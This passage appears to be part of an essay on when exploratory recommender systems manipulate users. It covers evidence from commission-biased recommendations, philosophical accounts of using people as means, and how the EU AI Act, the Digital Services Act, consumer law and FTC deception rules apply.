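| What the company publishes | Results, including failures | Successes, or nothing |

How a recommender treats failed options is the most telling sign of whether it is manipulating users. Suppose option A is worth 0.8 to each user and option B proves worthless. A recommender that is exploring stops after one user has lost 0.8 by trying B. If a recommender keeps sending a fifth of the 98 later users to B, those users lose almost 16 in total. Retesting an option occasionally can be legitimate, because restaurants change cooks, but the recommender should retest options that pay it nothing just as often.

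A company may also want both to learn about untested options and to earn higher commissions. In that case, the best evidence comes from comparing similar options that pay different commissions. Suppose two new restaurants each have ten ratings and the same average. If the one that pays a 15 percent commission gets three times as many recommendations as the one that pays 5 percent, the aim of learning about new restaurants doesn't explain the difference.

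These checks require the company to log, at the time of each recommendation, its estimate for every option, the probability of recommending each one, and what it would earn. Carroll and colleagues note that popular recommenders are proprietary and that a company has little reason to help researchers show that it manipulates people. Since October 2025, European law has allowed approved researchers to request unpublished data from the largest platforms to study systemic risks in the EU, but these rules don't cover a small restaurant app.

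Some systems have no clear aim to examine. An algorithm that tests layouts and notifications and keeps whatever increases engagement may settle on tactics that people would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. Michael Klenk addresses such cases by defining manipulation as careless influence, which disregards whether it gives people reasons for what they are led to do. By this standard, a designer who has checked that informed users would want to follow the advice is much less open to the charge of manipulation than one who has measured only clicks.

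### Using one person for the benefit of others

Arguments about manipulation often concern paternalism, which means influencing people for their own good. One defense of putting healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria is that it helps the customers it influences. The same defense sometimes applies to a recommender. The commuter who will make many more trips gains from trying B herself, so hiding A's value from her would be paternalistic. It would also be pointless, because she would agree to the test if the app explained it.

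When a user comes only once, by contrast, the recommender influences that person for the benefit of others. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues list influence that serves others' interests separately from secrecy and harm. Their category covers influence that helps later diners as well as influence that earns a company its commission. The benefit to later diners therefore doesn't remove the objection, although it may outweigh it.

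Renzo bases his version of the objection on Kant's rule against treating people merely as means. He thinks a manipulator makes a person's own reasoning serve the manipulator's ends. Designers of incentivized exploration do this with unusual precision, because they calculate how much a rational user can know and still choose B. Sobel proves that a sender who wants exactly the same outcomes as the listener never damages the listener in equilibrium. Likewise, a user who shared the recommender's goal of raising everyone's total would agree to try B even when told that A is worth 0.8, so the recommender has to conceal A's value only from users who don't share that goal.

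By contrast, Sarah Buss argues that manipulation doesn't take away a person's choice, and that a self-governing person wouldn't necessarily reject all manipulation. A diner might gladly use a service that occasionally tests restaurants on its customers, knowing that its good recommendations come from other people's trials.

A small example shows where the two sides disagree. A woman asks a friend where to eat. The friend knows a good place but sends her to an unknown one to find out whether to recommend it to others. Even if the meal costs little and turns out well, she has a fair complaint, because she asked for help and the friend used her request to gather information for other people. Now suppose she belongs to a group of friends who have agreed to take turns trying new places, and that whoever gives the advice won't say when it is someone's turn. She then has no complaint about being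 sent to an unknown place, unless it is always her turn or the place makes her ill.

Some philosophers think manipulation is always wrong to some extent, though a large enough benefit can outweigh the wrong. Others think there is only a presumption against it, which some settings remove entirely, as when an athlete misleads an opponent. The agreement between the friends removes the presumption in this way. A published policy can do the same for a restaurant app if users understand it and the burden is small and fairly shared.

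Without that understanding, the company has to argue that the benefit to later users outweighs the wrong to the explorer. This is hard to argue in the running example, because the benefit doesn't depend on deceiving anyone. A policy that users would accept if they were informed adds only 0.02 to total regret. If manipulation is wrong to some extent even when it does good, the company should use that policy instead of deceiving users. When no such policy exists, the company can still pay someone to try B or have its staff try it.

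The relationship also matters. Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of the relationship between the two people, and those terms vary from one relationship to another. A film site can reasonably tell its customers that some suggestions are experiments. A doctor who quietly made experimental suggestions would betray the patient's trust, even if the expected loss were equally small.

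### What the law prohibits

Since February 2, 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned some AI that uses subliminal or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts people's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower limit for small companies.

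Most exploration falls below the Act's harm threshold. A dull film or a slow route isn't significant harm, even if the company deliberately misled the user. The harm described in the Act's introductory text includes serious effects on health or finances, may build up over time, and need not be intended. A service that secretly tested unsuitable loans or treatments on its users could therefore break the ban, even if it only meant to collect data.

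The Digital Services Act's rule on deceptive design has no such threshold. Online platforms, apart from small companies, may not design or run their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. The law's examples include repeatedly asking people to reconsider a choice and making a service harder to cancel than to join. A false explanation beside a recommendation, such as "our best match for you" on a random test, seems closer to what this rule prohibits than the exploration itself does.

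The rule doesn't apply where EU consumer or data protection law already covers a practice. Consumer law forbids traders from misleading the average consumer, or leaving out important information they need, if this is likely to change a purchase decision. A user who knew that A was worth 0.8 would have decided differently. But shops don't have to tell customers everything they know about competing products, so a regulator would have a stronger case against a misleading label than against silence about A. Paid promotion is easier to judge because platforms must label advertisements, and traders may not present paid positions in search results as ordinary ones.

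In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive practices. Sobel summarizes its three conditions: the practice misleads, the FTC judges it from the viewpoint of a consumer acting reasonably, and it materially affects the consumer. He notes that a reasonable person might take messages literally or see through them. In the running example, only the literal reader is misled about what the recommendation means, so the outcome depends on which reader counts as reasonable. Under FTC policy, misleading a significant minority of reasonable consumers is enough, so a survey of what users think "recommended for you" means could serve as evidence in a case.

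Personalization makes manipulation hard to prove. Lauren Willis, a legal scholar cited by Carroll and colleagues, warns that a standard based on a typical consumer works poorly when a company shows each person something different, and that the company itself may be unable to reconstruct what it showed. To tell whether "try B" was an experiment, a sales pitch or honest advice, a regulator will need a log of the information the recommender had at the time.
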